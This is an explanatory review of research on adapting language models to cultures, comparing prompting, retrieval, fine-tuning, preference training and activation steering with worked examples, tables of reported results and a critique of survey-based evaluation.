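A Chinese participant who answers "luck" to the word "red" shows a connection she has learned so well that it comes to mind automatically. She isn't explaining Chinese customs to a foreigner, as someone posting under "#cultureshock" might be. If many people share this connection, it may affect how they interpret a red envelope or a red dress, though few would think to write it down.

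People's word associations also differ from those that models learn from ordinary text. For "Halloween", Americans mostly gave pleasant words such as "candy", "holiday" and "party", while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "monster", "skeleton" and "spider". For "emotions", people mentioned tears, while the model produced abstract words such as "empathy" and "sincerity".

But responses can differ for reasons other than culture. Americans answer "farm" to "country" because the English word also means the countryside, which the Chinese word doesn't. Associations can also come from outside people's experience of their own country. Chinese responses to "prison guard" included American television series, Stanford University and Charlie Chaplin. A model trained on these responses would learn something about what Chinese people watch and read, but little about Chinese prisons.

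### Do the words carry values with them?

Liu and colleagues used data from Small World of Words, a project that collects word associations in several languages. The English collection has about 12,000 cues with 100 participants each, of whom the researchers kept only the Americans. The Mandarin collection has about 10,000 cues with 55 participants each. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each language in two ways. In one, the model learned to list the words that people gave for a cue. In the other, it ranked ten given words by how often people had produced them and was rewarded for rankings closer to the human order.

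They tested the listing models on cues held back from training. Precision@5 is the overlap between a model's first five words and people's most common ones. In English, it rose 16% for Llama, from 0.754 to 0.875, and 20% for Qwen, from 0.633 to 0.761. In Mandarin, it rose 43% for Qwen, from 0.481 to 0.689, and 165% for Llama, from 0.260 to 0.689. Llama's Mandarin gain is so large mainly because its score started so low.

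The researchers then gave the models 221 questions from the World Values Survey, in English for the United States and in Chinese for China. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's answers, where lower is better. The last column shows the result for a much larger, untuned model of the same family, with 70 or 72 billion parameters.

| Country and model | Untuned | Trained to list | Trained to rank | Large model |
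|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Llama | 0.324 | 0.392 | 0.288 | 0.294 |
| United States, Qwen | 0.388 | 0.355 | 0.353 | 0.262 |
| China, Llama | 0.459 | 0.421 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| China, Qwen | 0.415 | 0.325 | 0.374 | 0.328 |

Seven of the eight trained models came closer to the survey, and some matched models about nine times their size, even though the training data contained no survey questions. If the associations were responsible, the models that learned them best should have improved most, but the reverse happened with Llama. Learning to list American associations made its fit to American values worse. In Chinese, training it to rank associations barely moved its rankings toward the human order (the correlation rose from 0.211 to 0.226), yet brought it much closer to Chinese survey answers than training it to list them did.

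Some of Llama's improvement may come from lower confidence. After it learned to list Chinese associations, its probability of believing in heaven fell from 97% to 85%, and its probability of valuing freedom above equality fell from 93% to 83%. A model that becomes less certain will usually move closer to any population that is divided or disagrees with it. Lower confidence can't explain Qwen's changes, because some of its answers reversed. Its probability of believing in heaven fell from 71% to 18%, compared with 12% of Chinese respondents, and its preference for freedom over equality fell from 83% to 33%, compared with 34% of respondents. Liu and colleagues chose these questions to illustrate the shift, so they aren't typical, but they are the best sign that the associations carried information about values.

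The pattern is weaker across the 50 questions on which Americans and Chinese people differ most. After training on Mandarin associations, Qwen was closer to the Chinese answers on 25 questions, up from 13 but still only half, and Llama on 24, up from 20. After training on American associations, Llama was closer to the American answers on 36 questions, up from 31, but Qwen on 26, down from 30.

Liu and colleagues compared their tuned models only with untuned ones, so training on any Chinese word associations could have produced part of the gain. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on the Chinese associations and another on the American associations translated into Chinese, then giving both the Chinese survey. Only a better result from the first copy would show that the associations' cultural content mattered.

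### Choices with money at stake

Economic games record what people do when a choice can cost them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything, so anyone who rejects a low offer gives up money. Because the rules can stay the same everywhere, researchers have used such games to compare 15 small-scale societies.

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* draws on this research, but uses the experiments to study how models behave after reading a cultural profile. No one seems to have trained a model on the choices that people in different cultures made. The adapters that Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues trained come closest, since the Global Preferences Survey uses questions that researchers had checked against experiments, but its country scores are still survey answers. On trust, people's answers to that survey and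 to the World Values Survey correlated at only 0.39 across 16 countries. The two surveys may measure different kinds of trust, which could help explain why comparing the adapters with human answers was inconclusive.

Having models play the games can't replace human records. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the effect of the stakes on models' cooperation varied with the language of the prompt, but doesn't interpret this as cultural because the wording varied too. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models overestimate how rationally people act.

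People's choices in a game also need interpretation. A player may refuse a generous offer because accepting it would leave her obligated to the other player, and a model trained only on her choice could misclassify this caution as spite.

### Reasons, restraint and missing people

The same problem affects records from everyday life. A man whose bank statement shows a monthly payment to his mother may be fond of her, afraid of his brothers' opinion, or repaying a loan. A chatbot advising him when money is short needs information about the reason, because he can delay repaying a loan but may not be able to put off a duty.

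Many norms forbid something, and people who follow them leave no record of doing so. If no son in a village ever asks his mother to pay rent, payment records can't show whether sons would be ashamed to ask or the idea has never occurred to anyone. An informant could explain which is true in one sentence. Word associations might give a hint if both "rent" and "mother" brought shame to mind, but single words can't express who may ask whom for what.

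The mother may be missing from the data. If she uses her son's phone, a platform will attribute what she watches to him, and if she can't read, she won't take part in a written association task. Small World of Words covers Dutch, Spanish and some other languages besides English and Mandarin, but Liu and colleagues leave open how much data a smaller language would need. Developers most need another source for the communities that write least online, but those communities are also likely to have the fewest purchases, clicks and typed responses to learn from.

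## How is cultural evidence put into a model?

A developer can give cultural evidence to a model as input text, use it to change the model's weights, or use it to alter the model's internal activity while it runs. In a NormAd scenario, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's dinner table in India, where many people consider this rude. The table uses this norm to show what a developer would prepare for each method.

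| Route | What the developer prepares | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A line that names India or states the norm | The text the model reads, for every question |
| Retrieval | A searchable collection with a passage on eating with the right hand | The text the model reads, depending on the question |
| Fine-tuning | Questions about such dinners, each with a good answer | The weights |
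| Preference training | The same questions, each with a better and a worse answer | The weights |
| Steering | Many situations, each with two opposite choices | The model's internal activity, but not its weights |

### Naming the country in a prompt

A prompt can state the norm, but only if the developer knew beforehand that hands would matter, and no prompt can list every norm in India. If the prompt only names the country, the model has to find the relevant norm in what it has already learned. This can help because models often have local knowledge that they don't use unprompted. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance with and without explicit cultural context differed by more than 10% in most of the models it examined. But it also found that answers became less varied as they became more local.

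The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They asked each question in the local language, first without naming a country and then naming one in three ways. They measured the distance between the model's answer and the country's response distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the survey, compared with its answer to the plain English prompt. A negative number means the model moved further away.

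| Model | Local language only | "I am from [country]" | "Answer as if you are from [country]" | "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best in three of the four models, and in Claude it tied with role-play. GPT-5.4's average distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini scored about as well, but it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

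Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a distribution of answers, and no single answer can match the responses of a divided country. On the duty to care for parents, the best possible answer for Germany would be "neither agree nor disagree", and by this measure it would still be about 0.26 away from the German responses.

The prompts helped most where countries differ in well-known ways. Answers to questions on religion improved more than most, and Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest gains. Trust in institutions was harder to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prediction prompt brought GPT-5.4's answers only 0.010 to 0.025 closer to those of respondents, and it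 moved Qwen's further away. General knowledge, such as the fact that Jordanians are religious, can move a model's answers in the right direction, but separating Britain from Canada takes more exact knowledge.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested one regional model each for Arabic (Jais-2-8B-Chat), Russian (YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B) and Hindi (Airavata). None predicted its home countries' answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did, but the regional models are much smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of local training.

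The wording closest to what a real user would write, "I am from India", had little effect on GPT-5.4. That isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who mentions her nationality hasn't asked for her country's majority opinion. For Sarah's dinner, a developer could have the model predict how the other guests would react before advising her. The experiment covered only survey questions, so it is unknown whether this would improve advice.

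### Fetching a passage

In retrieval, a program fetches passages similar to each question, so the developer does not have to guess which norms will matter. The developer needs a good collection of passages, and can correct or delete a passage without retraining anything.

The search can easily go wrong. If Sarah asks what to bring to a friend's dinner in Delhi, her question doesn't mention hands, so the program is unlikely to retrieve the passage she needs most. If she does mention her left hand, the program may return a passage about another country. The prompt in *NORMCRAFT* (2026) therefore warns the model that the retrieved statements "may describe a different country, group, or situation" and tells it to ignore those that do not fit.

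In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of retrieval with model-written passages. They prompted GPT-4o for if–then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, on 65 subtopics such as breakfast and weddings. GPT-4o then built chains, such as the stages from a proposal to a marriage, by filling in the steps between two actions and adding what would happen next. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

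Two native speakers per country rated a sample of the statements. They judged most to be correct, from 71% of those in Indonesian to 97% of those about England, but fewer to be specific to the country. For Egypt, they rated 57% of the English statements as specific but only 13% of the Arabic ones, so asking in Arabic did not bring out more local knowledge. Neither rating measured how common a practice is, so a statement could be rated correct and specific even if few families follow the practice it describes.

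The researchers then gave 12 small models three-option questions, with and without retrieved material. On IndoCulture, which covers 11 Indonesian provinces, chains in Indonesian raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average. On ArabCulture, which covers 13 Arab countries, Arabic statements raised accuracy by 0.4 points, and every other kind of retrieved material lowered it.

That small Arabic average combines large changes in both directions. With Arabic statements, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.3% to 59.6%, while the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B fell from 57.3% to 42.9% and Llama3.1-8B from 49.3% to 37.2%. The other ten models gained 3.2 points on average. The extracted statements described only one of the 13 countries, Egypt, so many questions came with passages about the wrong place. But Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B also fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers merely asked them to reason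 step by step, so any change to the prompt may have lowered their accuracy.

Retrieval helped more with writing. Tonga and colleagues had people rate short stories in English, and adding one chain raised the cultural relevance of Llama's Egyptian stories from 6.3 to 8.7 out of 10. A story can include any authentic detail that is retrieved, whereas a multiple-choice question usually depends on a particular one.

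Stronger models and live web search do not remove the problem. On *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions in many languages, web search gave limited and uneven gains. Less famous facts often appear only on local pages that search engines index poorly, and models also failed to use relevant pages that the search had found. On *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026), web search raised GPT-5's score on questions about videos only from 42.2 to 44.8, mainly because the model struggled to recognise what was on the screen.

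A correct answer after retrieval also doesn't prove that the passage helped. *CultureForest* (2026) tested models with and without the relevant norm and found that they sometimes reached the right verdict through general social reasoning. A model might guess that Sarah had offended someone just because the question asks about her hand.

### Training on good answers

A fine-tuning example for this norm would pair the question "Should Sarah pick up her bread with her left hand?" with a good answer. Training raises the probability of each word in that answer. If training works, the model applies the norm without finding a passage, even when Sarah doesn't mention her hands. The developer needs examples varied enough to show when the norm applies. Without them, the model may memorise an answer about bread or wrongly tell left-handed guests in Denmark to switch hands. Zhao, Li and colleagues argue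 in *CultureRL* that examples teach norms only indirectly and that models often fail to generalise from them.

Training for one group can also affect others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared models with the survey answers of 63 groups in three countries, defined by sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik-11B-v3 on the five groups it fitted worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. The misfit fell by 16.8%, and all five groups improved. But the worst fit was now for elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that training moved the bias instead of removing it. The new ranking alone does not establish this, because other groups must become the worst once the first five improve enough. But it shows why a developer should check the groups that were not in the training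 data.

### Having models write the examples

Good examples are expensive, so several projects have models produce them. CLCA, which Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) present in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, takes its idea from research on how children learn a culture by imitating others and understanding their intentions. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 adapts social situations to a culture, for example by moving a meeting from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Each situation has two characters with private goals.
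2. Llama-3.1-70B plays both characters. Its instructions include information from Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map.
3. GPT-4 filters out poor dialogues, and a model labels the intention behind each turn and whether it reflects a cultural expectation. One label describes a speaker staying humble towards someone of higher status.
4. Smaller models train on the dialogues and on the task of identifying the intentions.

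The researchers tested seven small models on 44 World Values Survey questions, asking each model to answer as 1,000 respondents from each of five countries (Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico). They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' answers and the real ones, where lower is better. Llama-3.1-8B improved most, from 0.601 to 0.511, and its accuracy for individual respondents rose from 31.6% to 39.7%. Five other models improved by between 0.005 and 0.043, while Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse.

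Training Llama-3.1-8B on conversations about mathematics produced about a fifth of the gain, so most of the gain depended on the social material. Dialogues without intentions gave a score of 0.570, and intentions without dialogues gave no benefit. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, which supports the idea behind the method.

It is less clear that the model learned about five particular cultures. The role-play instructions drew on the Inglehart–Welzel map, so some of the World Values Survey's content may have reached the smaller models through the dialogues. The score also counts refusals as errors, so a model could raise its score just by refusing less often. Swapping the countries, as Cao and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain depends on the culture.

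CulturePark, an earlier project from 2024, also uses role-play. Its models play people from different cultures who discuss survey questions, and the conversations become training data. CulturePark therefore starts from stated opinions, whereas CLCA starts from situations in which the characters have something to do other than discuss their opinions.

### Can a model simulate views it has not learned?

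Role-play can bring out knowledge that a model has but rarely uses, and it can pass knowledge from a large model to a small one, but it can't create knowledge about a community. Suppose a model has learned nothing about whether families in Djibouti excuse a left-handed guest. If a developer asks it to play a host there, it will probably rely on what it has learned about Arab hosts in general, and 10,000 dialogues will mostly repeat the same guess.

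Generating more dialogues only shows the model's existing assumptions more precisely, whereas interviewing more people improves an estimate because each person adds some information about the community. Checking the dialogues with a second model doesn't help if that model is missing the same information. The simulated communities in Yao and colleagues' study also varied less than real ones, so a model trained on simulated members may underestimate how much a community disagrees.

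New information has to come from a source outside the model, such as an interview or an ethnographer's notes. A model can usefully turn one informant's account of left-handed guests into 50 questions about different meals, though the evidence still comes from one informant.

### Learning from a better and a worse answer

A preference pair adds an answer to avoid. For Sarah's dinner, the better answer might advise her to eat with her right hand, while the worse one might tell her to use whichever hand feels natural. Preference pairs are useful when a model tends to give a plausible answer that would cause offence.

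Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. For each answer, it calculates

shift = log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the frozen copy),

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The model is then trained to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × (shift of the better answer − shift of the worse answer)),

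where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. At the start, both shifts are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two shifts. It would also be 0.626 if the better answer became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. The model would then have learned to avoid the bad advice, but it would also be less likely to give the good advice and might say something else entirely.

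With DPO, whoever labels the pairs also chooses which answer counts as better. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) builds pairs from survey statements by matching a text that affirms a value with a generated text that opposes it. The researchers mark the opposing text as better when they want the model to endorse the value less, so the same pairs could train a model in either direction.

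### ArabPref

*Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) applies preference training to all 22 countries of the Arab League. Its dataset, ArabPref, covers 200 topics, including eating with the right hand and accommodating left-handed guests. It records differences between countries that would be lost if they were treated as a single "Arab culture". For example, in the preferred answers, alcohol is forbidden in Saudi Arabia, allowed in licensed places in Jordan, and treated in a relaxed way in Lebanon.

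Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the pairs from travel guides, official travel advice and CultureBank. Native speakers checked the test pairs but not the 31,060 training pairs. They kept all 329 English test pairs for Egypt, but only 51 of 137 for Djibouti and 32 of 144 for Somalia, possibly because the model and its sources contained little about those two countries. If the 488 English training pairs for Somalia are equally poor, Somalis would reject about 380 of them.

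Liang and colleagues compared three training methods on ArabPref combined with the Arabic part of CARE, Guo and colleagues' preference dataset. Supervised training uses only the good answers, DPO uses pairs of better and worse answers, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. GPT-4o rated the models' replies for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores in English first, then in Arabic.

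| Model | Before training | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.23 / 3.13 | 4.12 / 3.36 | 3.78 / 3.76 | 3.85 / 3.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.41 / 3.89 | 4.36 / 3.94 | 4.38 / 4.27 | 4.19 / 4.32 |
| Jais-adapted-7b-chat | 3.41 / 3.40 | 4.50 / 4.42 | 4.39 / 4.28 | 3.52 / 3.86 |

Every cultural score rose, but no method was best in every case. Supervised training did well in English but seriously harmed Qwen's Arabic, whose score for fluency and correctness dropped from 3.98 to 2.60. GPT-4o's cultural ratings correlated with those of native speakers at about 0.7, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

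The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where some of the wrong options described behaviour from other Arab countries. DPO raised Qwen's accuracy from 63.3% to 68.6% in English but only from 57.6% to 58.7% in Arabic. The models may have learned the style of a culturally sensitive answer more readily than the differences between neighbouring countries. GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% in English and 75.9% in Arabic without this training, so choosing a stronger model would have helped more than any of the three methods.

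A developer working with a small community may have only a few dozen examples. Liang and colleagues compared supervised training, DPO and DITTO, a method designed for small datasets, on Qwen with 10 to 100 examples. DITTO first trains the model on human-approved answers. The model then generates its own answers to the same questions, and DITTO builds preference pairs that rank the human-approved answers above the model's answers, and the model's later answers above its earlier ones. It then trains the model on these pairs with DPO and repeats the process.

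All three methods improved on the untrained model, and supervised training and DITTO did better than DPO. None matched training on the full dataset. DPO's weaker result may partly reflect its settings. In the main experiments, each DPO update used a learning rate 20 times smaller than in supervised training, and 100 examples allowed only about 20 updates. If the small test used the same settings, DPO could have changed the model only slightly. Even so, a developer with 50 good answers has no obvious reason to write 50 bad ones before trying supervised training.

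### Steering a model while it runs

When a model reads text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Steering changes these numbers directly. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) used steering to move three small models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

They had Gemini write 600 scenarios based on the ten survey questions behind the map. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. Half of the scenarios served to find a direction for each axis. The researchers gave the model a scenario followed by the more secular choice, recorded the activations in one layer, and repeated this with the more traditional choice. Subtracting the second list from the first removes much of what the two texts have in common.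 Averaging over many scenarios then gives

direction = average of (activations with the secular choice − activations with the traditional choice).

When the model later answers a new question, a program changes its activations in four selected layers:

new activations = old activations + α × direction.

A positive α pushes the answer towards secular values and a negative one towards traditional values. The developer can change α or switch steering off at any time, because steering doesn't change the model's weights.

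The method shifted all three models, though α had to be 0.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, while 0.2 was enough for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. But shifting a model along one axis also shifted it along the other, by 0.7 to 0.9 times as much. A developer who made a model sound more religious would also reduce its emphasis on self-expression.

Dang and Masud consider this link realistic because the two axes also correlate across countries, at 0.474. But if both axes have the same spread, that correlation means a country one unit higher on one axis is on average only about half a unit higher on the other. The values were linked more tightly in the models than they are across real countries. Russia, for example, is fairly secular but doesn't score high on self-expression, and it would be hard to move a model to that position with one push.

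Averages can also hide the effects of steering. When the researchers steered Qwen along the survival–self-expression axis, the overall change was almost zero, but its answers about work moved by 0.15 towards self-expression and its answers about law moved by 0.22 towards survival.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, combined steering with a prompt describing typical survey answers in Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. On average, the combination brought the models closer to the countries' positions than either method alone. It also reduced the unwanted movement along the other axis, most clearly in Llama, where it fell from 0.72 to 0.53 of the intended movement. However, Gemma's accuracy on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell from 60.8% to as low as 53.0%, while the other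 two models lost at most about three points.

To check their scenarios, Dang and colleagues asked 65 people in Vietnam to answer both the survey questions and matching scenarios. The two sets of answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics. For the other four, steering may have changed the models' choices in the scenarios without changing the value the survey question measures.

Steering is poorly suited to Sarah's dinner. A developer could derive a direction by contrasting many examples of meals eaten with the right hand and with the left, but that direction might also contain politeness, tradition or a general idea of India. *YaPO* (2026) identifies this mixing as a particular problem for closely related cultures, such as those of the Middle East. Even a direction that captured only hand use would push every answer the same way, including advice to a left-handed guest whom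 the family would excuse. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which commercial services do not provide (Huynh, Dao and colleagues, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*).

### Facts, norms and contested values

The experiments above used different models and tests, so their scores can't be used to rank the five routes. It is better to decide where to use each route by looking at what it changes.

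Retrieval suits facts, such as which dishes people in Delhi eat by hand, because a developer can look them up, date them and correct them, and a user can check the retrieved passage. The weak results for retrieval are a reason to build a collection from sources that local people have checked, rather than rely on web search or statements written by another model. A small, stable set of facts can go straight into the prompt.

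Giving a model a passage about a norm is not enough, because the model has to detect when the norm applies even if nobody mentions it. The most direct way to teach this is fine-tuning on varied situations, including exceptions such as the left-handed guest. Preference pairs are worth adding once people from the community have identified the model's recurring mistakes. If neighbouring countries differ, as the Arab countries do on alcohol, the prompt should name the country, and retrieval can supply the local rule.

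Contested values need a different approach because training a model on one answer favours one side. Indian parents, for example, may disagree about whether to make a left-handed child switch hands. A preference pair would label some of those parents' view as the worse answer, and steering would push every user towards the same side. If a user asks what people think, the model can retrieve the distribution of survey responses, or predict one if no survey exists and label it as a prediction. If a mother asks what she should do about her own child, she can use those figures to judge what reactions to expect from relatives, and the model can then prompt her to say what matters to her.

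## Do survey-based tests show that adaptation worked?

The usual test of a model adapted to Germany, for example, is to ask it survey questions and compare its answers with those of Germans. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave models questionnaires. Their measures range from accuracy to several kinds of distance between distributions of answers.

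The simplest score is whether the model picks the population's most common answer. Others compare average answers or whole response distributions. The table applies these scores to three imaginary models answering the question on the duty to care for parents. Germans average 2.86 on this question, on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). Both distances run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

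| Model's answers | Most common answer? | Gap from German average | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "agree" | Yes | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Always "neither agree nor disagree" | No | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Each option as often as Germans choose it | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second model almost matches the German average with an answer that few Germans gave. It scores slightly better than the first model on Wasserstein distance but much worse on Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. A researcher could therefore change which model ranks higher by changing the measure.

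All these scores treat each question separately, so they don't measure how one person's answers are related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický correlated the answers to every pair of questions, both in World Values Survey (WVS) data and in repeated runs of four small models. When Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to American ones as those of another Western country. But its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American pattern, while the patterns of different countries were only 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The model's answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's are. This is only a rough comparison, because repeated runs of one model aren't separate people.

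A position on the Inglehart–Welzel map condenses the answers further, into two coordinates, so two models can share a position even if their answers are quite different. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) calculated the coordinates from the ten questions behind the map. They took the average answers of 88 countries, found the two weighted combinations along which the countries differ most, and applied the same weights to a model's ten answers.

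### Learning the culture or learning the questionnaire

A high score is weaker evidence of adaptation when the test resembles the training data. A model fine-tuned on WVS questions can learn which end of a scale usually means agreement, how often people choose extreme options, and which answers are popular nearly everywhere. This would improve its predictions for Germany on new WVS questions, even if it had learned nothing about Germans. In the wrong-country test by Cao and colleagues, most of the improvement remained, which suggests that this happens.

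Some tests are even closer to the training data. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained models on the answers of 20 people per country and tested them against other people's answers to the same 31 questions. This is good enough for their main purpose, to study how fine-tuning affects the variety of a model's answers. But a model could improve its score on this test by memorizing the popular answer to each question.

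Models can also learn survey results in pretraining, without any cultural adaptation. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found signs of this by expressing a model's accuracy as a number of human respondents:

worth = average variance of one respondent's answer ÷ model's average squared error,

where the variance for a question is the sum over its options of share × (1 − share). A model worth 23 respondents predicts a population's answers as accurately, on average, as interviewing 23 random people would. If the population splits 60–40, a sample that small typically misses by about ten percentage points.

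On 21 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents. On six other survey programmes, it was worth between 13 and 79. One of those six is also American, so better knowledge of Americans can't fully explain the difference. The model's training data probably included published GSS results.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

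Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions that researchers make when they judge a model's culture from survey answers:

- Stability: the model's cultural leaning stays the same when only the format of the test changes.
- Extrapolability: a model that fits a culture on a few issues will also fit it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can make the model answer reliably as a member of a given culture.

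They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2411, all of which newer models have since replaced.

To test stability, they put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to the models and varied the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because on a four-point question any change in a single answer is at least 0.33, whereas national averages can differ by any amount. If a third of the answers moved by one step, the average shift would already be about 0.11. Still, a test can't show whether a model leans towards Germany or Japan if reversing the options affects the answers as much as the country does.

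In a second experiment, the models judged job applications without being asked about values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, while keeping their content. This produced 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Khan and colleagues varied the instructions and had the models either compare the two letters or rate each one separately.

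Asking the model for reasons before it gave a rating had a large effect on its preferences for long-term versus short-term orientation (an effect size of 0.77), but almost none for power distance (0.02). Changing the number of points on the rating scale had effects of at most 0.09. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had effects of up to 0.37. Khan and colleagues consider these roles interchangeable for this purpose, but a coach and a manager could reasonably look for different things in a letter.

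To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by all six dimensions and again by only some of them. With few dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. Human scores showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to language models. A good fit on individualism is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on anything else.

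To test steerability, Khan and colleagues asked the models to answer as people from the 15 countries. With the anthropological prompt from *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt with worked examples reduced this to 1.94. On average, a country's answers were therefore closer to another country's than to any model's. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages, which tend to lie close together between the points of the scale. Because the two prompts gave such different results, one failed prompt doesn't establish that a model can't represent a culture.

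The paper's last experiment shows how easily a test's answer options can create a finding. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found such a ranking when they made the model choose without a neutral option, but when they added "no preference", it chose that option every time.

Newer models' answers can still change with the wording of a question. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, the ten map questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, though most of the changes were small on the ten-point scale.

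For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad divided the variation across repeated runs and wordings by the spread between models. The variation was larger than the spread in 42% of cases. This ratio can be high because a model is erratic or because the models all give similar answers, so it doesn't measure how well a test distinguishes countries. It does show that a single run can't support fine comparisons between models.

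### What changes when multiple choice is removed?

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate God's importance from 1 to 10, so a test that lets the model answer in its own words is closer to ordinary use. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared four formats: the original options, the same options in reverse order, an open question that demanded a clear stance, and an open question that let the model answer freely. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 (70B), Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 to answer the ten map questions and Hofstede's 24 as people from Germany, Bangladesh and the United States.

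In one example, GPT-4o played a married man from Berlin and rated God's importance at 6 on a scale where 10 meant "very important". When the scale was reversed, it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale. In a free-text answer, it said that spirituality can be personal and isn't a universal necessity.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models fit a culture better when they can answer freely. With English prompts and partial credit for near misses on the map questions, a free format fitted best in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, the reversed options in three and the original options in two. This is only modest support, since two of the four formats were free and one of them would fit best about half the time by chance. The results for Bengali prompts don't add usable evidence, because three of the four columns repeat English results for a different format,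 which looks like a copying error.

The free formats also changed the question. In the multiple-choice version, the model rates how justifiable abortion is, while in the free version it gives an opinion on the claim that abortion is always justifiable. Someone who would answer 7 out of 10 might well reject that claim. GPT-4o then converted each free reply into a survey option. Its choices matched those of two of the researchers on about 96% of 200 replies, but people found vague answers about God or abortion hard to place on a ten-point scale.

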